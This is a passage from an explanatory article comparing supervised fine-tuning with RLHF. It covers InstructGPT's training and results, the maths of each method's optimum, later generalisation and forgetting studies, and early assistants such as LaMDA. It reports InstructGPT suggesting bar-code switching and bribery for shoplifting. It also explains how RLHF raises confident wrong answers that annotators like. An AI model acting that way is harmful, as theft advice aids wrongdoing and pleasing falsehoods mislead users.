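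$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\ 0.8,\ 1.2)\,A\big),$$

where "clip" replaces any value outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearer end of the range. Suppose a token had probability 0.30 and a positive advantage. The objective increases as the probability goes up to 0.36, and beyond that there is nothing more to gain. With a negative advantage, the gain stops at 0.24. The reason for the limit is that the advantages describe answers written by the old policy and become less reliable as the new one moves away from it. OpenAI made eight updates per round, each on 64 of the 512 answers. In the first of these $\rho$ is exactly 1, so the limit matters only from the second update on.

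The clip and the KL penalty both keep the policy from changing too much. The clip limits how far the policy moves within one round, but many small moves in the same direction can still add up. The KL penalty instead depends on the policy's total distance from the reference model. Annotators most liked the results from KL coefficients of about 0.01 to 0.02, and results were poor with no penalty or one a hundred times as large.

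### The alignment tax and the pretraining mix

Training with PPO at first made the models worse at several standard tests of reading, reasoning and translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an *alignment tax* and worried that a large drop in performance would tempt developers to use more capable models that had not been trained this way.

Their remedy was to keep doing some pretraining during PPO. For every episode, the program also takes eight passages from GPT-3's original training text, and adjusts the parameters to make those passages more probable. The full objective is

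$$E\left[\,r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, E\big[\log \pi(x_{\text{pre}})\big].$$

The first average is over prompts and the policy's own answers, and $\beta$ is the KL coefficient of 0.02. The second is over pretraining passages $x_{\text{pre}}$, and $\gamma$, set to 27.8, is their weight. OpenAI called this version PPO-ptx, and "InstructGPT" normally refers to it. The table shows results for the 175-billion-parameter models with a few worked examples in the prompt, and higher is better throughout.

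| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The mix recovered most of the lost performance with little or no drop in annotators' ratings. The recovery was less complete when the prompt contained no examples. In that setting, InstructGPT scored 15.2 on DROP, compared with 27.5 for GPT-3. Reinforcement learning was not the only cause of the decline, since the SFT model scored only 15.8 on the same version of DROP and did slightly worse than plain PPO on HellaSwag.

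The researchers tried a seemingly simpler solution on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a stronger KL penalty, which also holds the model near its starting point. Even at a hundred times the normal strength, it did not restore the lost scores, and it sharply lowered the reward.

### How InstructGPT compared with GPT-3

In the main test, annotators compared the models' answers to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, annotators preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time. GPT-3 did better with carefully chosen examples before each request, but annotators still preferred InstructGPT 71 per cent of the time.

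Customers had written these prompts for an instruction-following model, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. So the researchers repeated the test with prompts customers had written for GPT-3, and the results were much the same.

On tasks such as summarising, where everything in the answer should come from the supplied text, InstructGPT also made up information less often than GPT-3, in 21 per cent of answers against 41 per cent. Its gains on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, are less clear. According to the paper's introduction, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but the improvements in human ratings are described in the results section as small but significant. The smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than GPT-3 at the same size.

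The toxicity of InstructGPT's output depended mainly on its instructions. When instructed to be respectful, it produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction it was no better than GPT-3, and when instructed to be offensive it was considerably worse. It showed no improvement on tests for social bias.

SFT and PPO for the largest model together took less than 2 per cent of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3. For OpenAI's customers, at least, training on human feedback was a much better use of computing than making the model a hundred times larger.

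### What each kind of training data contributed

GPT-3 is a weak point of comparison because it had not been trained to follow instructions. Models that had SFT but no reinforcement learning are more useful comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues made three of these by fine-tuning the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, one on the annotators' demonstrations and the other two on the public FLAN and T0 collections. Annotators compared each model's answers with those of the baseline, the model trained on demonstrations.

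| 175-billion-parameter model | How often annotators preferred it to the baseline |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 73.4% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 29.8% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 26.8% |

The first row is the paper's main evidence that RLHF improves on SFT alone. Annotators preferred the answer from the model that had gone through all the stages about three times in four. As with the Reddit summaries, though, that model was trained on more human data than the SFT model, because InstructGPT used rankings for 33,000 prompts in addition to the demonstrations.

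The training stages also used different kinds of prompt. Annotators wrote almost nine-tenths of the SFT prompts, and their demonstrations for these averaged only 38 tokens. Customers wrote four-fifths of the reward model's prompts, all of the PPO prompts, and the test prompts on which annotators judged the models. InstructGPT was therefore trained on far more prompts like those in the test than the SFT model was. The result is strong evidence that OpenAI's later stages improved the model, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning was the reason, because an SFT model trained on 30,000 good answers to customers' prompts might have closed some of the gap.

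The lower two rows compare only the training data, since the base model and training method were the same. The baseline had fewer than 13,000 demonstrations. The FLAN and T0 models each trained on about 900,000 examples, about 70 times as many, yet annotators preferred the baseline at least seven times in ten. They preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78 per cent of the time and to the T0 model 79 per cent of the time. The FLAN and T0 models both beat plain GPT-3 and were about level with GPT-3 given a good prompt.

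More training would probably not have helped. The researchers scored the FLAN model's answers with their reward model during training, and the score stopped rising after about 400,000 examples. They also used that score to pick the best version of each model, which if anything favoured the FLAN and T0 models.

They offer two explanations. First, public datasets consist mostly of tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18 per cent of customers' requests. About 57 per cent of requests were for open-ended writing and brainstorming, such as a short story about a bear who befriends a seal. Second, public datasets lack the variety of inputs that real users produce. The usage figures directly support the first explanation. The second is plausible, but the experiment cannot separate the two, because the demonstrations differed from the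 public data in both respects.

Tk-Instruct beat InstructGPT on Wang and colleagues' public tasks, so each model did better on requests that resembled its own training data. OpenAI's test requests came from paying customers, so success on them was closer to what a company selling an assistant needs. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that the broadest model would train on both kinds of data.

### Whose preferences, and who judged

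Most of the annotators who judged InstructGPT had also produced its training data, so the model might have learned their particular tastes. To check, OpenAI hired a second group who had produced no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. In another experiment, the researchers trained reward models on the choices of four-fifths of the annotators and tested them on the choices of the rest. The models predicted the choices of the held-out annotators with 69.6 per cent accuracy, only slightly below the 72.4 per cent they achieved for the annotators used in training.

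Those figures are close to the limit set by disagreement among annotators. Annotators in the first group agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time, and those in the second group 77.3 per cent. Usually only one person labelled each comparison, so where annotators would have disagreed, the reward model learned the preference of whoever happened to label it.

But the second group came from the same two companies, so the check is weak evidence about the wider public. Of the 19 annotators who answered a demographic survey, about three-quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino, Bangladeshi and American. For customers' prompts, annotators also had to guess from the text alone what the customer wanted, without seeing how the answer would be used.

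OpenAI's researchers had at least as much influence as the annotators, because they wrote the instructions and settled the difficult cases. Their instructions probably affected InstructGPT's answer to a question about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin. It replied that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately and listed factors such as the density of the cannonball. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged because they had told annotators to reward humility about uncertain matters.

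OpenAI told InstructGPT's annotators to put helpfulness to the user first when they produced training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The resulting model usually complied with harmful requests. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it suggested switching bar codes and bribing an employee. GPT-3 had responded to the same question with a list of other questions, including how to get away with murder.

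The choice of customers also mattered. For most of the project, people could use OpenAI's models only by joining a waiting list, which began with OpenAI employees. Ouyang and colleagues say InstructGPT demonstrates that the method can fit a model to one group's preferences. They do not claim that their researchers, annotators or customers were the right people to decide how a model should behave, and they doubt that any single model could satisfy everyone.

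## What supervised fine-tuning and RLHF each optimise

InstructGPT's final model beat its SFT model, but the two were trained on different prompts and different amounts of human data, so the result does not isolate what reinforcement learning added. A cleaner starting point is what each method would produce if training succeeded completely. An SFT model would give each answer as often as the demonstrators did, while an RLHF policy would start from the reference model's frequencies and shift them towards answers with high rewards. Both results follow from a few lines of algebra, and experiments since 2023 have tested some of their consequences.

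### The SFT optimum

SFT minimises the average negative log probability of the demonstrations:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\pi) = E_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[-\log \pi(y \mid x)\big].$$

Suppose many people answer the same prompt $x$, and a fraction $p(y \mid x)$ of them write the answer $y$. The loss for this prompt is then

$$-\sum_y p(y\mid x)\log \pi(y\mid x) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi).$$

The entropy $H(p)$ measures how varied the demonstrations are and does not depend on the model. The KL divergence is zero when $\pi$ equals $p$ and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when the model produces each response as often as the demonstrators do, including their mistakes.

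In real datasets most prompts have only one demonstration, so a model that fully optimised the SFT objective would recite it. Developers want the model to learn frequencies across similar prompts instead, such as how often demonstrators hedge, write lists or get a date wrong, and SFT largely achieves this.

### The RLHF optimum

Leaving aside InstructGPT's extra term for pretraining text, RLHF maximises the average reward minus the KL penalty. Since $r$ equals $\beta\log e^{r/\beta}$, both fit inside one logarithm:

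$$J(\pi) = E_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\beta\,E_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

The expression in the last denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not add up to one over all answers. Call its total $Z(x)$ and divide by it:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

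Substituting this into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

$Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is never negative, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. This policy multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales so that the total is one. An answer that the reference model never gives therefore keeps a probability of zero, however good it is. DPO later rearranged this formula to train on comparisons directly.

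### An example with three answers

Suppose demonstrators answer a prompt in three ways, writing A 50 per cent of the time, B 40 per cent and C 10 per cent. A reward model scores A at 0, B at 1 and C at 2. The SFT model learns to give each answer as often as the demonstrators do, and then serves as the reference model.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators, and the SFT optimum | 50% | 40% | 10% |
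| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| RLHF optimum, β = 1 | 21% | 47% | 32% |
| RLHF optimum, β = 0.5 | 6% | 33% | 61% |

With β at 1, the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which turn the three probabilities into 0.50, 1.09 and 0.74. Dividing each by their total, 2.33, gives the third row. Halving β squares the multipliers, so C becomes the most common answer.

A policy that always answered C would receive the full reward of 2, but its KL divergence from the reference model would be log(1/0.1), or 2.30, so at β = 1 the objective would be −0.30. The optimal mixture receives an average reward of 1.10, but its KL penalty is 0.26, so its objective is 0.84.

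Developers use much smaller values of β than these. InstructGPT's was 0.02, at which a reward difference of 1 multiplies the ratio of two answers' probabilities by $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the same difference means that annotators would prefer the higher-scoring answer 73 per cent of the time. The exact optimum would turn this moderate preference into near-certainty. Training stops long before that point, so the formula gives the direction in which training pushes the policy but predicts the final policy poorly. The result also depends on how long training runs and how large the updates are.

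Now suppose that C is wrong, but sounds authoritative and annotators like it. SFT reproduces it a tenth of the time, as the demonstrators did. RLHF raises that to 32 or 61 per cent. If annotators had caught the mistake and the reward model had scored C at −1, RLHF with β = 1 would have cut it to about 2 per cent. So RLHF can reduce mistakes that SFT would copy, provided annotators notice them, but it increases the mistakes that annotators like.

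### The two directions of KL divergence

The SFT loss contains $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi)$, usually called *forward KL*, which averages over the demonstrations. If people give an answer to which the model assigns almost no probability, the log of that probability makes the loss very large. The model therefore has to give some probability to every answer in the data, even if that means also giving some to answers nobody wrote.

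RLHF minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, or *reverse KL*, which averages over the policy's answers. It penalises the policy heavily for giving answers that the target would almost never give, and comparatively little for leaving out good ones.

The choice between forward and reverse KL matters only when the model can't represent the target distribution exactly, because otherwise both are minimised at the target. Suppose half of all letters should open "Dear Sir" and half "Hey mate", but the model has to choose the two words independently. Forward KL is lowest when the model picks each word half the time, so half of its letters open "Dear mate" or "Hey Sir". Reverse KL is infinite if the model ever produces those mixtures, so minimising it leads the model to use one correct greeting every time and never the other. Real language models can learn both greetings because they choose each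 word based on the ones before, but the same trade-off may arise with more complicated patterns.

RLHF uses both directions of KL divergence. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) describes fitting the reward model as minimising forward KL from the human comparisons, and the reinforcement learning step as minimising reverse KL to the optimal policy for that reward.

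### How the training signals differ

The SFT loss for an answer is a sum over its tokens, so, as Stiennon and colleagues objected, it does not distinguish a made-up fact from a harmless synonym. A reward model scores the finished answer, and one wrong word can lower the score of the whole. Lambert therefore calls SFT a per-token update and says RLHF works at the response level. PPO still adjusts the probabilities of individual tokens, but it bases the adjustments on a score for the complete answer.

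*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* explains that SFT can also be written as an unusual kind of reinforcement learning. The implied reward is zero for every answer except the demonstration, whose reward is one divided by the model's current probability of giving it. A demonstration that the model would already give one time in ten has a reward of 10, and one that it would give one time in a thousand has a reward of 1,000. SFT therefore pulls the model hardest towards the demonstrations it is least likely to give. The same survey describes a variant called DFT, which multiplies each token's loss by the token's probability to reduce this effect.

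SFT cannot mark an answer as bad. When it raises the probability of a demonstration, the probabilities of other answers must fall, but good alternatives can fall along with bad ones. In reinforcement learning, a negative advantage lowers the probability of the bad answer specifically.

The methods also differ in whose answers they use. *On-policy* training uses answers the current model has just produced, while *off-policy* training uses answers from people, other models or earlier versions of the same model. *Large Language Model Post-Training* points out that off-policy data can introduce behaviour a model would not reliably produce by itself, whereas on-policy data corrects the model in situations it gets into. For instance, expert demonstrators seldom write a wrong step and then recover, so their answers give the model little practice in recovering.

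On-policy training has a matching weakness, because it can only reinforce answers the model produces. InstructGPT's policy answered each prompt about eight times during training, so an answer with a probability of one in a million would almost certainly never have appeared, whatever its reward. This is a practical reason for running SFT first.

"On-policy" and "reinforcement learning" mean different things. Rejection sampling applies the SFT loss to answers the model wrote itself, and DPO in its usual form trains on a fixed set of comparisons.

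### Schulman's argument about knowledge

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and lead author of the PPO paper, argued for going beyond SFT in a talk at the University of California, Berkeley, in April 2023. He said that SFT can teach a model to state things it does not know, because the demonstrator and the model know different things.

Whether a demonstration encourages honesty depends on what the model learned in pretraining, which the demonstrator can't see. Suppose a demonstrator who knows about music writes that a minor composer was born in 1841. SFT on this answer trains the model to report facts it has learned if the date was one of them, but to supply a plausible year in a confident tone if it wasn't. A demonstrator who writes "I don't know" can also train a model that has learned the answer to withhold it.

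Reinforcement learning can avoid this problem because it scores the model's own answers. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one −3 and "I don't know" 0. Answering then has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only if the model has more than a 75% chance of being right. A model with some internal signal of its certainty can learn to answer above that threshold and say "I don't know" below it, without anyone having to find out which facts it has learned.

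Schulman's argument holds when the reward depends on whether the answer is true. But RLHF's reward depends on what annotators prefer, and an annotator who can't check the composer's birthday may well prefer the confident answer. OpenAI's results for InstructGPT don't support the argument either. On tasks where the answer should come entirely from the supplied text, the SFT model made things up less often than the final RLHF model. Those tasks measure faithfulness to a text in the prompt, though, and Schulman was talking about facts learned in pretraining.

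### Generalisation and diversity with a learned reward

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared SFT with RLHF that used reward models trained on people's comparisons. They used Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA for two tasks. For summarisation, they reused the Reddit posts and comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues and set β to 0.05. For instruction following, they used existing models from AlpacaFarm, a research framework for experiments with human feedback.

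To see how well each method generalised, they tested the models on inputs unlike those in training. They gave the summarisation models news articles. They gave the instruction-following models a mixed set of requests from other datasets, and then a harder set in which each request contained several steps that built on one another. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with reference answers and picked the better one.

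RLHF did better than SFT on both familiar and new inputs, and its advantage grew as the test inputs became less like the training data. Lambert's textbook makes the broader claim that RLHF "generalizes far better across domains" than instruction tuning. Kirk and colleagues' evidence is consistent with that claim, but it covers two tasks and one main model size, and it uses GPT-4 in place of human judges. As with InstructGPT, the RLHF models also learned from human comparisons that the SFT models never saw, so their advantage may come from the extra data rather than the training method.

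RLHF also substantially reduced the variety of the models' answers to a single input. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 500 inputs and measured how many distinct word sequences the answers contained, how similar they were in meaning, and how often they contradicted one another. On some measures, RLHF also made answers to different inputs more alike.

The formula for the optimum helps explain the first of these effects, though it does not predict a loss of variety in every case. In the example with three answers, two draws from the SFT model match 42 per cent of the time. At β = 1 the figure falls to 37 per cent, because RLHF moves probability from the most common answer to rarer ones. At β = 0.5 it rises to 49 per cent. At Kirk and colleagues' setting of 0.05, the exact optimum would give C almost every time. Variety disappears when β is small enough that the highest-scoring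 answer takes nearly all the probability, even from answers that score almost as well.

Answers to different prompts are probably similar because the reward model gives higher scores to the same features, such as a certain tone or layout, whatever the prompt. The formula alone does not explain this similarity, because it treats each prompt separately.

SFT may also account for part of the loss of diversity. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, a study presented at the machine learning conference ICLR, tracked two kinds of diversity in a series of models through a typical training pipeline: how widely a model spreads its probability over the next token, and how much its complete answers vary. The study reports that SFT and reward-based training affect the two kinds differently, so researchers who use only one measure can attribute the loss to the wrong stage.

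Kirk and colleagues asked whether the trade-off between generalisation and diversity was fundamental or a defect of existing methods. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) provides some evidence for the latter. Its method adds a bonus for novelty to the usual reward. On MT-Bench, a set of test questions unlike the training data, the resulting models gave more varied answers than ordinary RLHF models, and GPT-4 also scored those answers higher.

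### Why training on a learned reward helps

A reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and sampling new answers from the policy adds none. Swamy and colleagues therefore asked why anyone should train a reward model and then run reinforcement learning, instead of training the policy on the comparisons directly. They proved that both routes lead to the same policy under ideal conditions. The main conditions are perfect optimisation, and reward models and policies that can represent the same set of preferences.

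In practice the longer route did better. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. They trained two policies from the same SFT model for the same number of steps, changing only the data. The first trained with DPO on the original human comparisons. The second wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model trained on the same human comparisons ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the best and the worst. GPT-4o, acting as judge, clearly preferred the second policy. A round of this training also improved a policy already trained with DPO on the human data. When the researchers varied the number of human comparisons, the gap in win rate stayed at about 10 to 12 percentage points.

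Their explanation is that judging is simpler than writing, so a good judge is easier to learn from limited data. They compare this to a maze, where recognising a successful route only requires checking that it reaches the exit without going through a wall, but producing one requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. Training the reward model first finds a fairly simple judge, and the search for a policy then only has to consider policies that such a judge would rate highly.

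If this idea is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested two such cases. In the first, summaries were only two words long, and on-policy training gained about one percentage point at most. In the second, they measured quality by ROUGE-L overlap with a particular human-written summary. Judging then requires knowing that summary, and anyone who knows it could write it out. On-policy training brought no improvement in this case.

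Swamy and colleagues present their account as the one with the least evidence against it. Another explanation is that the extra samples simply made optimisation easier, but then more of them should have helped, and nearly tripling the number of prompts made almost no difference. Their account is a good reason to keep the reward model and the on-policy step when training on comparisons. Every policy in the study began with the same SFT, so the study does not show whether comparisons or demonstrations would work better if annotators spent the same time on each.

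### Generalisation with checkable rewards

Much of the later debate about SFT and reinforcement learning relies on experiments with tasks where a program can check the answer. These experiments involve no annotators and no model of human preferences, so they bear only indirectly on RLHF. They provide evidence about on-policy training and learning from wrong answers, but not about the effects of optimising for human approval.

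In the best-known study, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 that accepts images. In one task, the model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other task, the model had to navigate city streets. It trained with compass directions such as "north" and was then tested with "left" and "right". The prompt always stated the rule in force.

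Chu and colleagues also changed the visual inputs between training and testing. They trained models on black cards and tested them on red ones, and trained models on routes in New York and tested them in other cities. All the models began with some SFT, then were trained further with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using equal amounts of compute.

| Test on unfamiliar conditions | Starting model | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
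|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation in text, new direction words | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation with images, new direction words | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Cards as images, new colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation with images, new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

Every score rose after reinforcement learning and fell after SFT. The figures for new direction words are for single steps. The drop from 80.8 to 1.3 per cent is so large that it suggests the SFT model had stopped using the stated rule.

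The study's other results qualify its title. Without any SFT, reinforcement learning failed because the model rambled and the program couldn't find an answer to score. Reinforcement learning also couldn't repair a model that had been through too much SFT. Where it did help, a good part of the benefit seems to have come from letting the model revise its answer after feedback from the checking program. With ten rounds of checking, the card game score under new values rose by 6 points, but with one round it rose by only half a point.

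Another problem with the SFT data was that every example followed the same rule, so a model could fit the data perfectly while ignoring the sentence that stated the rule. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) makes this criticism and tests it on decision-making tasks. Varying the training prompts stopped the SFT model from relying on their surface form, and adding worked reasoning to the answers helped it with harder problems. With both changes, SFT matched or exceeded reinforcement learning. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also focuses on the data. It accepts that SFT generalises less well than RL in models that handle images, and tries to narrow the gap by filtering the SFT examples.

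Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, identified another imbalance. Comparisons often use the same prompts for both methods, but SFT trains on one correct answer to each, while reinforcement learning generates many (eight in their experiments). They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve benchmarks in other subjects. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on these from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one answer per prompt did about as well as reinforcement learning on mathematics but worse on the other subjects.

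They then ran SFT on more answers. With about 39,000, the number of correct answers reinforcement learning had produced, SFT nearly matched reinforcement learning on the other subjects. With about 138,000, the total number produced, it matched reinforcement learning. The additional 98,000 or so answers were wrong, but training on them still helped. Hou and colleagues suggest that many contained useful intermediate steps. They also found that larger datasets included more of the rare solution methods, which seem to be what carries over to other subjects.

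The source of the answers also mattered. SFT on answers from a reinforcement-learned version of the base model led to better generalisation than SFT on answers from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model. The best large dataset took 90 per cent of its answers from the reinforcement-learned model and 10 per cent from Qwen3-14B, and SFT on this mixture generalised better than reinforcement learning. This is strong evidence against the idea that the SFT loss inevitably produces memorisation, but weaker evidence that developers can skip reinforcement learning, because most of the data came from a model trained with it.

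### Forgetting

Fine-tuning on a new task can damage a model's existing abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared this forgetting under SFT and reinforcement learning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning used a checkable reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. Across dozens of training runs with different settings, it improved the new skill with almost no loss of older abilities. SFT reached similar scores on the new task only by losing some of those abilities.

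How much a model forgot depended on how far its answers to the new task had moved from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence. To study this, the researchers built a small task in which a network sees a handwritten digit and has to name any digit of the same parity, so "4" is a correct response to a picture of a 2. Many different policies can achieve a perfect score. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, whichever method had trained the network. In the language models it explained 71 per cent.

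Reinforcement learning stays close to the original model even without a penalty because it reweights answers that the model already gives. Suppose that, of the three answers above, B and C are correct and A is wrong. Keeping only the correct answers and rescaling changes the probabilities of A, B and C from 50, 40 and 10 per cent to 0, 80 and 20. The resulting policy has a KL divergence of 0.69 from the original, the lowest possible for a policy that is always right. If the demonstrations for SFT all give C as the answer, the SFT model is also always right, but its divergence is 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the policy closest to the original among those that are always right.

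Reinforcement learning's use of the model's own answers or its use of wrong answers could have been responsible. Shenfeld and colleagues trained on the chemistry questions in four ways to separate the effects of the two.

| | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers | Little forgetting | Little forgetting |
| Answers from elsewhere | More forgetting | More forgetting |

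Wrong answers made little difference, and the benefit came from on-policy data. The top left cell amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers. In the digit task, SFT on labels chosen to be as close as possible to the original network's output caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

Other researchers have since built this into SFT. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that replace expert demonstrations with the model's own correct answers and corrected rewrites, and others that add a KL penalty to the SFT loss.

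The result may not carry over to RLHF itself, because InstructGPT's alignment tax was larger with PPO than with SFT on reading comprehension and translation. A plausible reason is that a pass-or-fail reward stops changing the policy once all the model's answers are correct, whereas a learned reward can nearly always go higher, so training keeps changing the policy.

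## The first assistants at four laboratories, 2022

Most experiments that compare SFT with reinforcement learning date from 2023 or later, so the laboratories that built the first assistants had to choose a method without them. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) summarises the recipe of 2022 and 2023 as one pipeline of SFT, reward model and reinforcement learning, but practice in 2022 varied more. Google used only supervised learning, Anthropic had almost no demonstrations, and DeepMind, then a separate laboratory under the same parent company as Google, added a second reward model to detect broken rules.

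| Assistant | Method published | Parameters of largest model | Supervised training | What people judged | Use of the judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA (Google) | January 2022 | 137 billion | Filtered conversations and corrected answers | Single answers | Filtering and ranking candidate answers |
| InstructGPT (OpenAI) | January 2022 | 175 billion | Demonstrations | Rankings of 4 to 9 answers | Reward for reinforcement learning |
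| Anthropic's assistant | April 2022 | 52 billion | Imitation of a prompted copy of the model | Pairs of answers | Reward for reinforcement learning |
| Sparrow (DeepMind) | September 2022 | 70 billion | Model-written answers that raters liked | Sets of answers, and whether a conversation broke a rule | Reward for reinforcement learning, and ranking candidate answers |

### LaMDA's ratings and filters

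*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a chatbot from the same family of Google models that FLAN used. Crowdworkers chatted with it about any topic, and others judged whether each reply was sensible, specific and interesting. If a user says "I love Eurovision", the reply "Me too" is sensible but not specific, because it would fit almost anything a user might love. Sensibleness alone is a poor target, because a program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" scores 70 per cent on it, higher than some large dialogue models. In another 8,000 conversations, some of them deliberate attempts to provoke the model, crowdworkers checked the replies against a list of safety objectives.

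LaMDA learned to predict these ratings with the ordinary next-token loss. Each training example contains a conversation, a reply, the name of a quality and the rating, but the loss is computed only on the rating. The same model can therefore write a reply and then rate it by processing a few extra tokens. In use, the model writes several candidate replies, and the program discards those with a low safety score. It ranks the rest by adding up the predicted probabilities that a reply is sensible, specific and interesting, with triple weight on sensible, and sends the user the highest-ranked one.

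The ratings also had some influence on how the model wrote. Google used them to score 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the pretraining data and fine-tuned LaMDA on the best 800,000. In PPO, a negative advantage lowers the probability of a bad reply, but no part of LaMDA's training specifically did this, so the filter had to catch bad replies every time.

To reduce invented facts, crowdworkers checked LaMDA's claims with a search tool and rewrote its replies, and LaMDA learned to imitate both steps. In one conversation, it first drafted a reply saying that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired Miró, although she held her first solo exhibitions only in the 1970s, after most of his career was over. After two searches, LaMDA dropped the claim and instead mentioned her background in Japanese flower arrangement, with a link.

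After this training, 73.2 per cent of LaMDA's replies that made claims about the world were supported by a known source. Making the base model larger improved conversation quality but did little for safety, whereas fine-tuning improved both. LaMDA beat crowdworkers on interestingness, although Thoppilan and colleagues call them a weak baseline because they had little training and no incentive to write well. Crowdworkers with access to the search tool were still far ahead on factual support.

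### Context distillation

Anthropic began with a prompt of 14 invented conversations, 4,600 words in total, which it placed before every request. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes the method. Two of the researchers wrote the conversations without much planning, and in each one the assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. None shows the assistant refusing a dangerous request, but the prompt also improved large models' scores on tests of harmlessness.

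A prompt of that length requires computation on every request and takes up space in the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can read at once. Fine-tuning on the 14 conversations would avoid this, but it has a different effect from prompting. For example, a model prompted with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63 predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on that list learns that such lists are common, and it will not start with 64 when given an empty prompt.

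*Context distillation* trains a model to behave as if it had just read the prompt. The program takes passages from a large body of ordinary text, such as the pretraining data. It runs the original model on the prompt followed by a passage, and records the probabilities it gives to every possible next token. It then runs a copy of the model on the passage alone, and adjusts the copy until its probabilities match. With $C$ for the prompt, $X$ for the passage, $p_0$ for the original model and $p_\theta$ for the copy, the loss is

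$$L(\theta) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big).$$

The training is supervised, but the model learns to match another model's probabilities rather than answers written by people. This worked nearly as well as the prompt itself. Crowdworkers preferred the prompted model to the trained one about 53 per cent of the time.

Askell and colleagues also tested when learning from comparisons works better than imitation. For answers with many grades of quality, such as summaries, a model trained to rank them was much better at picking out the good ones than a model trained to imitate good ones. For pass-or-fail questions, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests, the two methods differed little. These results support collecting comparisons for open-ended requests, though the experiment measured how well models rank answers, not how well they write them.

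### Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant

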